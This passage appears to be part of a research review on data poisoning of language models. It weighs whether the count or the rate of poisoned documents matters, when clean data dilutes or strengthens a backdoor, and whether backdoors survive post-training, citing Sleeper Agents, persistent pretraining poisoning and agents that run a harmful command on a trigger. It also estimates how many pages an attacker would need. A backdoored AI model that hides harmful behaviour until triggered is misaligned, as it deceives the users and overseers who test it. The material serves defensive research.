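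Google's Gemma 2 family was an exception, with larger versions apparently less susceptible. The trend becomes statistically significant for all three kinds of poison when Gemma 2 is excluded, but Bowen and colleagues excluded it after seeing the results, so that finding deserves less weight. They suggest that the overall trend may be due to sample efficiency, meaning that larger models tend to learn more from each example. Another possible explanation is that safety training is easier to remove from larger models, which would explain the harmful answers but not a backdoor in code.

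Later work on backdoors found the same trend. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports, from only a few runs, that a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The poison was meant to make the finished models, which work as agents that issue commands to a computer, run a harmful command after a trigger. With a trigger that never occurs in normal text, the smallest model did so at least once in 32 attempts on 2.1% of test prompts, the middle one on 4.0% and the largest on 10.5%. Since the data was the same each time, the difference must come from the models.

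Souly and colleagues may therefore have found that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant because larger models learn faster, which offsets a slight dilution by clean data. They raise this possibility themselves. The dilution would not help defenders much, because developers generally enlarge their models and training sets together.

### How far the result reaches

The backdoors in the pretraining experiments only made the models produce gibberish or German. Souly and colleagues chose these behaviours because they could measure them before post-training. In its summary, Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors" and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more harmful ones. Souly's team planted a harmful behaviour only during fine-tuning, where fewer outsiders can reach the data.

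The models were also far smaller than current leading ones. Their largest training set, at 260 billion tokens, was less than a twentieth the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. No model was trained on more than about 40 tokens per parameter, while the larger Olmo 3 model was trained on around 170. A backdoor that survives a fourfold increase in clean data at a fixed model size might not survive a much longer training run. The models in the main pretraining runs also did not go through realistic post-training, so those runs don't show how many of the backdoors would have reached users.

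Two studies from 2026 suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters for harder behaviours too, but that 250 is not enough for them. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model 161 times to make an agent take a hidden harmful action, varying the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately. As Souly and colleagues would predict, success rose with the number of poisoned examples and showed no steady relation to their share of the data. However, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. Chance played a large part near that threshold, where four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

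Hu and colleagues had far less success with a small number of poisoned documents. They put 2,500, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, into the training data of their largest model, where they made up 0.0005% of the tokens. After post-training, the agent ran the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts. With 200 times as much poison, the figure for a comparable run was 20%. Each figure comes from a single run, and post-training may have removed part of the backdoor. The amount of clean text also never changed, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the data. The results do show that an attacker cannot assume that 250 documents will be enough for a dangerous backdoor because they were enough for one that produces gibberish.

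Anthropic argues that the finding is of limited use to attackers because their main difficulty is getting any text into a training set. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer. The argument is weaker for an attacker who can't guarantee inclusion. At the odds that Graf and colleagues estimated for website comments, that attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, compared with about 4 million to get in the 5,400 documents that a constant poison rate would have required.

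The strongest evidence against a constant count comes from research on memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, from once to 256 times each. They then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models memorised the same text less well when the training set was larger. Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive text with more data, a remedy that Souly and colleagues found ineffective against backdoors.

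The *k*/(*k* + *m*) argument does not predict this effect of corpus size. If a password appears in only one document, no clean text contradicts it, so adding more clean text should make no difference. Forgetting is a likely reason that it does. Each training step on other text changes the weights a little, and a larger corpus puts more of these steps between one appearance of the password and the next. In a separate experiment, Wei and colleagues inserted text during only one phase of training and found that models could forget it once it stopped appearing.

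A gibberish backdoor may resist dilution because it is easy to learn. The 250 documents all teach the same simple association, while a model must retain many exact details to recite a passage. A complicated backdoor could behave more like a memorised passage and so be easier to dilute. This is a guess, because neither study tested both kinds of learning in the same models.

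## When more clean data does weaken poison

The case for dilution is much stronger when an attacker wants to spread false claims about real companies, drugs or politicians than when the attacker uses an invented trigger. People write about real subjects all over the web, and a larger crawl collects more of what they write. An invented trigger appears in no honest document, so *m* in the formula *k*/(*k* + *m*) stays at zero however much clean text a developer adds.

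Suppose one document in every million correctly answers some question about a company. A corpus of 1 billion documents then contains 1,000 correct answers, and 250 poisoned documents have a weight of 250/1,250, or 0.2. A corpus of 15 billion contains 15,000 correct answers, which reduces the weight to about 0.016. The simplified learner therefore gives the false answer one time in five after training on the smaller corpus and about one time in sixty after training on the larger one. To get back to one in five, the attacker would need 3,750 poisoned documents, the same share of the larger corpus as 250 was of the smaller one. That would mean trying about 2.9 million pages instead of 190,000, at the odds Graf and colleagues estimated for website comments.

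The developer gets this protection without detecting any poison, so it works just as well against poison that no filter would recognise.

### Thinly covered subjects

More clean data protects against poison only to the extent that it covers the subject the poison targets. The table shows the share of documents on a subject that 250 poisoned ones make up, for progressively rarer subjects.

| Honest answers in the corpus | Weight among 1 billion documents | Weight among 15 billion documents |
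|---|---|---|
| One per million documents | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| One per 10 million | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| One per 100 million | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| One per billion | 0.996 | 0.94 |

In the last row, the larger corpus contains only 15 honest answers, so the poison still dominates. Many questions probably belong in the lower rows, because *m* counts only the documents that answer the question. Thousands of pages may mention a small manufacturer without saying whether it ever recalled a product. A company founded last month has almost no coverage.

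Small languages have a similar problem if a model answers questions mainly from text in the language of the question. The Portuguese corpus behind Manacá-1B has 33.7 million documents, so a subject covered by one in a million of them would have about 34 clean documents, and 250 poisoned documents would make up 88% of the documents on it. A multilingual model may also draw on English text, which would lower that share for subjects that English speakers write about.

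The calculation also assumes that the attacker's contribution stays at 250 documents while the corpus grows. A developer who crawls more of the web may also collect more of the attacker's pages. The Pravda network's English site, for example, grew roughly a thousandfold in Common Crawl within a year. If poison spreads across the web as fast as clean text about the subject, adding more data won't reduce its weight.

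### The lethal dose

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed an upper limit on the protection a developer could get from additional data, even with the best possible defence. They conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs *n* clean samples to answer a question accurately, no defence can tolerate more than about *N*/*n* poisoned samples in a training set of *N*. The conjecture leaves open a constant factor in this limit. The attacker in their formal version knows what clean data looks like and can remove samples as well as add them. The attack succeeds if the learner does no better than guessing on one particular input, so a model can be easy to poison on one question and hard to poison on another.

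If one sample in *n* is poisoned, a random draw of *n* samples contains one poisoned sample on average. Since *n* clean samples were only just enough to learn the answer, replacing some of them with poisoned samples leaves too few clean ones.

Suppose a learner has to memorise the mayors of 1,000 cities from samples that each name one random city and its mayor. Knowing one mayor doesn't help with the others, so the learner needs on the order of 1,000 samples before a given city is likely to come up. In a training set of 1 million samples, *N*/*n* is 1,000, and every defence fails at around 1,000 poisoned samples. In a set of 10 million, the limit is around 10,000. The number of poisoned samples a defence can tolerate therefore grows with the training set but stays at about 0.1% of it.

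In this example, *N*/*n* is also the number of honest samples about each city, so the result agrees with *k*/(*k* + *m*), where the false answer has a probability of one half when *k* equals *m*.

Wang, Levine and Feizi prove the conjecture for memorisation tasks like this one and for two other kinds of task. In the first, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to find the right label for each group. In the second, each class forms a round cloud of points with a normal distribution, and the learner must decide which cloud a new point belongs to. The proofs exclude some learners, such as one that gives the same answer whatever its training data.

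An argument about telling two possible worlds apart supports the general claim. Let *δ* be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two worlds assign to any event. A learner needs at least about 1/*δ* samples to tell which world it is in, and an attacker can make one world look exactly like the other by changing a share *δ* of the samples. If the correct answer differs between the two worlds, the attacker can hide it. The general claim is still a conjecture. Researchers have proved it for some tasks, but not for language modelling.

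A defence based on voting can come within a constant factor of the limit. Suppose 1,000 samples are enough to train a reasonably accurate classifier. A developer with 1 million samples could split them into 1,000 groups, train a classifier on each, and take a majority vote. Each poisoned sample can affect only one classifier. If 900 vote for the right answer and 100 for the same wrong one, the attacker has to switch about 400 votes. With 10 million samples, the developer could train 10,000 classifiers, and the attacker would have to switch about 4,000 votes.

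This is consistent with the finding by Souly and colleagues that a constant number of documents can plant a backdoor. The conjecture limits what the best defence can achieve, whereas they tested ordinary training without one. Each of their models trained on all 250 poisoned documents. If a developer divided the corpus among 1,000 models, most would get no poisoned documents, and the rest would probably get too few to learn the backdoor. More clean data can therefore help a defence that uses it to train more models that vote on the output, even when it doesn't protect a single model trained on everything.

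In the memorisation example, clean data can't help at all if a city never appears in honest samples. The learner has no way to find out who the city's mayor is, so its tolerance for poison is zero. Clean data might help more against an invented trigger, because a good learner might infer from ordinary text that an unfamiliar word should not change its behaviour. The models in the backdoor experiments did not infer this once they had been trained on enough poison.

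Models that need fewer clean samples raise the limit. Wang, Levine and Feizi made the classifiers in a voting defence more data-efficient by training them on more varied altered copies of their images. The number of poisoned samples the defence could provably withstand roughly doubled on a standard set of photographs and more than tripled on a set of road signs, at similar accuracy. In ordinary training, however, data efficiency can also help the attacker, as it may have with the larger models that Bowen and colleagues poisoned.

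### Experiments with false claims

Graf and colleagues tested how much poison it takes to make small models favour one entity over a rival, using three pairs. Without poison, their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, preferred the entities that the attack was meant to promote 55.3% of the time. That figure rose by 3.0 percentage points when 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned, by 9.5 points at 0.01%, and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. (These figures are for the model before post-training.)

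More poison produced a larger shift, but far from proportionally. Cutting the poison from 0.1% to 0.01% only halved the effect, and the next tenfold cut removed about two-thirds of what was left. For a well-covered subject, *k*/(*k* + *m*) predicts that a tenfold cut removes nearly nine-tenths of the poison's weight. Dilution may therefore work more slowly than the formula implies, though the effect measured here was a preference between two names, which isn't the same as the probability of a false statement.

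Earlier work also explored changing a model's beliefs through pretraining. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that poisoned pretraining data could shift models' preferences between pairs of alternatives, even after post-training.

In the best-known experiment, Alber, Yang and colleagues put false medical articles into The Pile, a public training set, and trained models on the result (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and The Pile contained more than 14 million references to these topics. In the heavier attacks, they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of these fields with misinformation. The resulting models gave more harmful answers on the targeted topics and on other medical subjects.

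The researchers then reduced the dose. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes their result for vaccines. Replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 false articles increased harmful content by 4.8%. Tangermann's headline claim that this compromises "the whole thing" is too strong, because the reported increase was modest and the poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks. The benchmark result is still worrying, since a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

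This experiment may not count against dilution, even though the 60 medical topics averaged more than 230,000 references each. A page can mention vaccines without contradicting a particular false claim about them, so *m* may have been much smaller than the number of references.

Alber and colleagues did not test whether 2,000 articles would have the same effect in a larger training set. In a passage quoted by TechSpot, they estimate that an attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. That is twenty times as many articles for twenty times as many tokens, so they assume that the poison rate matters and that 2,000 articles would not be enough for the larger dataset.

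Alber and colleagues propose checking what a model writes. Their software finds medical terms in an answer and looks up the claimed relationships between them in a knowledge graph, a database of established links such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that figure with precision, was 85.7%. This implies that about 80% of its alarms were correct. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, says the check runs on consumer hardware. The check can work however the error got into the model, but only on subjects for which someone has compiled reliable facts.

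Even when clean pretraining data covers a fact well, it can give little protection against concentrated poison that comes later. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, continued training eight finished models, with 0.5 billion to 48 billion parameters, on false statements about national capitals. The correct capitals are among the best-covered facts on the web, and the models had presumably seen them many times. After 1,000 false statements per country, the models ranked the false capital above the true one in 95.8–100% of direct tests. After 500, two of the smaller models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases each.

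The false facts had much less influence on decisions. Tian and Rizoiu built a guessing game in which a fixed program chose one of eight cities using a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. The program chose the false capital only 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often with poisoned models than with models given the same training with true statements. The poisoned models also caused other mistakes, and the program's overall accuracy fell by 3.3–26.4 points. Testing only whether a model names the false capital would therefore overstate how often the false fact leads to a matching decision, and would miss other errors.

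The researchers also trained a model on real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts had claimed that police in New South Wales arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had in fact reported legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom were charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The training data included 100 passages from the false posts, which made up 1.76% of the tokens. The model then mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the questions did not mention arson. The share of poisoned text was thousands of times higher than an attacker could expect in pretraining, so the experiment shows what kind of claim a model can absorb, but not how little poison is needed.

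### Damage to the whole model

Dilution should work best against an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything, because that attacker has to compete with the entire corpus. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how quickly such damage grows with the poison rate. They measured the damage as the percentage increase in a model's perplexity on clean text, compared with an otherwise identical model trained without poison.

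Standard theory predicts that the damage is proportional to the square of the poison rate. Consider a model with a single weight *w*, and let *w* = 0 be the value that gives the lowest loss on clean text. Near that point, the extra loss on clean text is ½*hw*², where *h* says how steeply the loss rises on either side. Poison at a low rate *ε* adds a pull of strength *εb* on the weight. Training settles where the two forces balance, at a distance of about *εb*/*h* from zero, and the extra loss there is

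½*h*(*εb*/*h*)² = *ε*²*b*²/(2*h*).

The weight moves in proportion to the poison rate, but the loss curve is flat at its minimum, so a small move raises the loss very little. Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds for a model with many weights, as long as its loss varies smoothly and the clean optimum is a proper minimum. If an attacker's contribution stays fixed while the corpus grows tenfold, the damage should fall a hundredfold.

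Their own training runs did not follow this rule. They pretrained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 9 billion to 40 billion tokens, with poison that taught the models to produce gibberish or switch to French after a trigger. Damage on clean text rose roughly as a power of the poison rate, but the exponent was usually not a whole number, and it changed during training and with model size. They describe the exponent as starting near 1, then falling during training in the smaller models and rising in the larger ones.

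The exponent determines how much a developer gains from more clean data. A tenfold reduction in the poison rate cuts damage by a factor of 100 if the exponent is 2, by 10 if it is 1, and by only about 3 if it is 0.5. When the exponent is low, dilution still reduces the damage, but by much less than the standard theory predicts.

Halder and colleagues suggest that rare examples are responsible. In their simplified model, each training example gives information about one of many separate quantities, and a few extreme examples carry much of the information. The learner caps extreme values, and a higher cap preserves more of the information in rare examples but gives poison more influence. With the best cap, the damage has an exponent of *q*/(*q* + 2) when each quantity has only a few clean examples and 2 − 2/*q* when each has plenty, where *q* measures how quickly extreme examples become rare.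 For *q* = 2, these exponents are 0.5 and 1.

When each quantity has plenty of clean examples, a lower poison rate weakens the poison's influence on every quantity. When clean examples are scarce, a lower rate means poison reaches fewer quantities, but a single poisoned example can still badly distort any quantity it reaches. The same is true of thinly covered subjects, so a larger corpus may reduce the average damage while leaving some subjects just as exposed as before.

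The researchers acknowledge that the connection to language models is still a hypothesis. They used higher poison rates than most work on targeted attacks, and they warn that the pattern may not hold at very low rates. Those low rates are also the least useful to an attacker who wants general damage, since the harm may be too small to notice.

### When clean data helps the attacker

In all of these cases, clean data either weakens poison or leaves it unchanged. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where clean data makes poison stronger. In the main experiment, a model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, in response to prompts that contained a particular first name. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another model's habits even from data like this if both started from the same base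 model.

When Clarke and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the model on the 5,000 lists alone, it never answered in German. They then mixed the same lists with 100,000 clean ones, written for users with other names or no name and without the German instruction. This model answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if the prompt contained the original name, and none if it didn't. Training on the poison alone for equally long still produced no German, so the additional training steps were not the reason. Twenty times as much poison without clean data produced German answers to at most 4% of questions.

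They also kept the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers was zero with no poison, peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and returned to zero when all the lists were poisoned.

The effect appeared in other settings. A model trained on 600 examples of obsolete bird names rarely adopted a 19th-century manner on other topics. After the team added 20,000 examples with current bird names, the model adopted that manner in 71.9% of answers to prompts with the trigger. In an image classifier, 9,000 clean digits raised the success rate of a backdoor from 9.8% to 60.5%. A third experiment used examples of a model cheating on its tasks, with an instruction that explicitly asked it to cheat. Under that instruction, harmful answers to unrelated questions rose from 6.7% to 15.7% when four-fifths of the examples were clean.

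Poisoned examples alone don't show the model what to associate the behaviour with. In the number experiment, every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name). The model links the German habit mostly to the task, which makes up much more of each example, so the habit doesn't show in ordinary conversation. Clean examples contain the task without the habit. Once the model has seen enough of them, only the name reliably predicts the habit.

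Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model. The share of the habit that carries over to ordinary questions with the trigger is

1/(1 + *c*/*k* + *c*/(*a* + *su*)),

where *k* is the number of poisoned examples, *u* is the number of clean examples, and *s* says how closely the clean examples resemble the poison, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the trigger. With the values that the researchers chose for illustration (*a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a share of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. If the clean examples have nothing in common with the poison, *s* is zero and the share stays at 0.03.

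The kind of clean data mattered in these experiments. When the team replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German habit did not appear. In the cheating experiment, some general datasets produced a weaker version of the effect, and a set of school mathematics problems produced none. The number of poisoned examples also mattered. Even with 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the German habit.

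The risk that clean data will strengthen a backdoor is a more immediate concern for fine-tuning than for pretraining. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models and a tiny image classifier, but did not test pretraining. They also found that more clean data weakened the backdoor again once the average training batch contained less than one poisoned example. The largest pretraining run by Souly and colleagues had about one poisoned document per billion tokens, far less than one per batch. In fine-tuning, however, a developer might test a supplier's dataset by training a model on it alone, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by adding clean data of the same kind.

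### Count or rate

A fourth kind of attack spreads a preference through many ordinary-looking examples without any trigger. Clean data does seem to weaken this kind. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that mixing it in can reduce the effect if the developer has enough data they can trust. Clarke and colleagues cite a similar result by Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in which a model's preference almost stopped passing to another model once a quarter of the training data came from a model without that preference.

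Even with invented triggers, the number of poisoned examples needed does not always stay constant as the dataset grows. Clarke and colleagues also cite Rando and Tramèr (2023), who could not plant a backdoor that worked on every kind of request when they poisoned less than about 5% of the preference data. This fits the idea that only easily learned behaviours persist as clean data is added.

The table compares the four goals. Only the experiments on invented triggers varied the amount of clean data widely while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed. The experiments on beliefs and general damage mostly changed both the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data, so the argument that the share matters for those goals relies partly on theory.

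| Attacker's goal | What matters more | What the experiments held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Make a model respond to an invented trigger | Count, at least for simple behaviours; similar clean data can even help the attacker | Souly and colleagues: the number of poisoned documents, while clean text and model size grew. Clarke and colleagues: the model and 5,000 poisoned examples, while clean data grew |
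| Change a belief about a real subject | Probably the poison's share of the documents that answer the same question, so a small count can be enough for a thinly covered subject | Graf and colleagues: model size, while the poison rate changed. Alber and colleagues: 100 billion training tokens in the vaccine test. Tian and Rizoiu: 1,000 false statements per fact, across eight models |
| Make the whole model worse | Rate, though damage may fall more slowly than its square | Halder and colleagues: model size, training length and clean text, while poison was added |
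| Spread a diffuse preference | Rate | *Phantom Transfer*: the type of attack, while clean data diluted the poison |

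## Whether later training removes what pretraining learned

The travel company in the earlier example would still have to post-train its model before releasing it. If post-training erased the hotel owner's backdoor, no user would get the false answer, however easily the 300 pages had entered the pretraining data.

Clean post-training could overwrite the backdoor by teaching the model a different behaviour that carries over to triggered inputs. Conversations in which the assistant checks whether a hotel is open before discussing it might do this, even if none of them mentions the village. The model could also forget the false claim, as the models trained by Wei and colleagues forgot text that had stopped appearing in their training data.

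There is also good reason to expect the backdoor to survive. The company doesn't know that the village matters, so its post-training conversations almost certainly never mention it. Without such a mention, the assistant never gives the false answer, so nobody corrects it. The simplified learner described earlier, which keeps a separate answer for each kind of input, would keep its backdoor.

A real model uses the same weights for every input, so clean examples can affect the backdoor without containing the trigger. Let *B* be the model's loss on triggered inputs when the attacker's answer counts as correct, so that a stronger backdoor means a lower *B*. A training step on clean data moves the weights by −*ηc*, where *c* is the gradient of the clean loss (the direction in which it rises fastest) and *η* sets the size of the step. If *b* is the gradient of *B*, a small step changes *B* by about

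−*η*(*b* · *c*).

When clean training and the backdoor pull the weights in opposite directions, *b* · *c* is negative, *B* rises, and the backdoor weakens. When the two directions are unrelated, the product is close to zero and the step barely changes the backdoor. When they agree, clean training strengthens the backdoor. A developer can't tell which case applies, because calculating *b* requires knowing the trigger.

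Souly and colleagues kept training poisoned models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor, which made the models switch to German, gradually weakened, but faster in some models than in others. Although the models differed in how the poison had been mixed into their training data, the backdoor had worked almost every time in all of them just after the poisoning. A high attack success rate at one moment is therefore a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last.

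Fine-tuning may also hide what a model has learned without removing it. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) found that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying capabilities. It usually added a thin "wrapper" that made those capabilities seem different, and a few steps of further training on a related task brought them back. The study covered ordinary capabilities, but a backdoor might behave the same way. Broader tendencies from pretraining can persist too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that text about AI systems in the pretraining data made models more misaligned, and that adding text that portrayed AI positively made them less so, an improvement that remained after fine-tuning and preference training.

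### The experiments of 2024

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues deliberately trained backdoors into language models and then tried to remove them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave a certain year and exploitable code when it gave the next. With the later year as the trigger, its code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. In another model, a fixed marker in the prompt activated the backdoor.

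Neither supervised safety training nor reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers reliably removed the behaviour. Adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. In some settings, it taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that merely resembled the trigger no longer exposed the backdoor.

These models learned their backdoors after pretraining, from large amounts of malicious fine-tuning data that an outsider who can only publish web pages could not supply. The experiments show that safety training can fail to remove a thoroughly learned backdoor, but they do not show how thoroughly a model would learn one from scattered web pages.

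Later attempts to reproduce the result had mixed success. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes five Llama models, with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters, that repeated a hostile sentence whenever the trigger appeared. Fine-tuning on normal, helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers in the style of a pirate completely or mostly stopped the behaviour in four of the five, but the backdoor came back when the team trained models to talk normally again.

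In some runs the backdoor disappeared early in the clean fine-tuning and returned later, without any new poisoned data. A developer who tested the model in between would have thought it clean. Yet the same team easily removed the backdoors from three models that other people had trained, and concluded that durable backdoors are harder to create than the 2024 paper suggests. Whether a backdoor survived depended on details such as the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights after each batch of examples.

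In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data, which an outsider might be able to tamper with. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models and gave them preference training, both on clean data, and compared the finished models with unpoisoned ones.

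| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeat the prompt, which may contain private information | Yes | Persisted; models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Answer harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
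| Favour one product over another, or get a factual comparison wrong | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |

Here, "persisted" means only that the researchers could measure a difference from a clean model. The gibberish backdoor easily met that standard. Poisoning 0.01% of tokens worked about as well as poisoning 0.1%, and the backdoor still clearly persisted at 0.001%, or about a million tokens. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote gibberish no more often than clean ones.

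Safety training may not fully explain the failure with harmful requests, which seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*. The trigger still changed how these models responded, often making them produce broken text instead of a refusal or a usable answer. The researchers suggest that their models, which had seen only about 5% of a full pretraining run, may not have been capable enough to learn to answer harmful requests coherently.

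### A backdoor that reached a finished agent

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues carried a harmful backdoor through a more complete training pipeline. The command-line agents had 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion or 4 billion parameters, and poison made up 0.1% of their pretraining tokens. All the later training used clean data. Fine-tuning used about 135,000 examples, half of them about command-line work, and 15,000 examples of safe behaviour. Preference training used 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers to sensitive requests, and reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks.

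The team tested two kinds of trigger for the harmful command. One never occurs in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to plant it in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other is ordinary text that can appear in a user's own request. For each trigger, the team ran the agents on about 1,000 prompts, 32 times each. The table shows averages over three training runs, with the range in brackets.

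| Trigger and model size | At least one success in 32 tries, after fine-tuning | At least one success in 32 tries, after all post-training | Success on a single try, after all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text, 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% |
| Ordinary text, 4 billion | 92.0% | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% |
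| Rare text, 0.6 billion | 3.1% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| Rare text, 1.7 billion | 6.8% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| Rare text, 4 billion | 13.1% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

The backdoor survived fine-tuning and became easier to see, because the pretrained models had not yet learned the conversation format that the test used. With the rare trigger, the largest model ran the command on only 0.4% of prompts before fine-tuning and on 13.1% afterwards. A developer who ran this test only on the pretrained model could easily have missed the danger. Without a reliable measurement from before fine-tuning, the experiment can't show how much of the backdoor post-training removed. Preference training then changed little, and reinforcement learning lowered the average rate in some cases. No average in the table fell to zero, although the rate did in at least one run of the smallest model with the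 rare trigger.

The figures for 32 tries are relevant because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The risk was also uneven across prompts. If the largest model had had a 1.8% chance of acting on the rare trigger at each try, whatever the prompt, about 44% of prompts would have produced at least one success in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of prompts.

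Tests on clean inputs did not reveal the poisoning. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, the poisoned agents never ran the harmful command on a standard set of 300 command-line requests, and they ran it in at most 0.06% of tries on the rare-trigger tasks with the trigger removed.

This result required a lot of poison. The 0.1% of tokens that were poisoned came to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as the 250 that planted a gibberish backdoor. At the odds Graf and colleagues estimated for website comments, an attacker would have to try to poison about 385 million pages to plant that many. The poison's style also mattered. When the team planted the same ordinary-text trigger with documents in a different style, the largest model ran the command on only 3.2% of prompts.

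The 1.4% success rate with 2,500 documents came from one training run with the rare trigger. It amounts to 0.07% of single tries, or roughly 22 out of 32,000. With 250 documents, the backdoor failed completely in all five combinations of model size and trigger that the team tried.

Single runs are hard to interpret because chance seems to play a large part in the results. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens and 50,000 poisoned documents ran the command on 20.8% of prompts with the rare trigger. That is about five times the average for models of the same size trained on a larger corpus with ten times as much poison. The experiment shows that a dangerous backdoor can survive clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, but it doesn't establish the smallest amount of poison needed.

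### Does scale help the attacker or the developer?

In Hu and colleagues' runs, larger models were more dangerous after post-training, but Graf and colleagues found the opposite with planted preferences between rival companies. They pretrained five models on about 40 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned each on clean conversations and safety data. The table shows how far poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining tokens shifted the models towards the attacker's preferred companies, compared with clean models of the same size.

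| Parameters | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

All five models learned the preference about equally strongly in pretraining, but the larger ones lost more of it in fine-tuning. Each score is based on only 20 held-out comparisons per pair of companies, so the difference between 4% and 14% probably means little. The overall decline is easier to believe because it appeared with all three poison formats the team tried, and with one of them the largest model kept none of the preference.

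At a lower poison rate, 0.001% of tokens, pretraining shifted the smallest model's preference by 3.0 points and the largest model's by 11.2. After fine-tuning, the shifts were almost equal, at 1.8 and 2.3 points. Larger models may learn more from each poisoned example and also more from each clean one. If so, the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

Differences between the two studies could explain their opposite trends. Graf and colleagues planted a general preference without a trigger, so ordinary conversations could counteract it directly. Hu and colleagues planted a response to a trigger that was absent from the clean data. They also trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smallest received about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25. Graf and colleagues used a larger corpus for larger models, so their largest model was trained on 20 times as much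 poison as their smallest.

The two studies also measured different things. Graf and colleagues calculated how much of an effect remained, whereas Hu and colleagues could only report how strong the backdoor was at the end. A larger model could lose a bigger share of its backdoor and still end up with a stronger one than a smaller model. The model sizes also barely overlap, since three of the five models in the comparison of companies were smaller than the smallest agent.

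Other experiments don't settle the question. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* found that larger models were more likely to leak their prompts, but found no clear pattern for the other three behaviours. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a model with 8 billion parameters, not one with 70 billion. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the models they tested. That is possible, but their largest model had only 4 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that confirming it would take far more computing power than they had.

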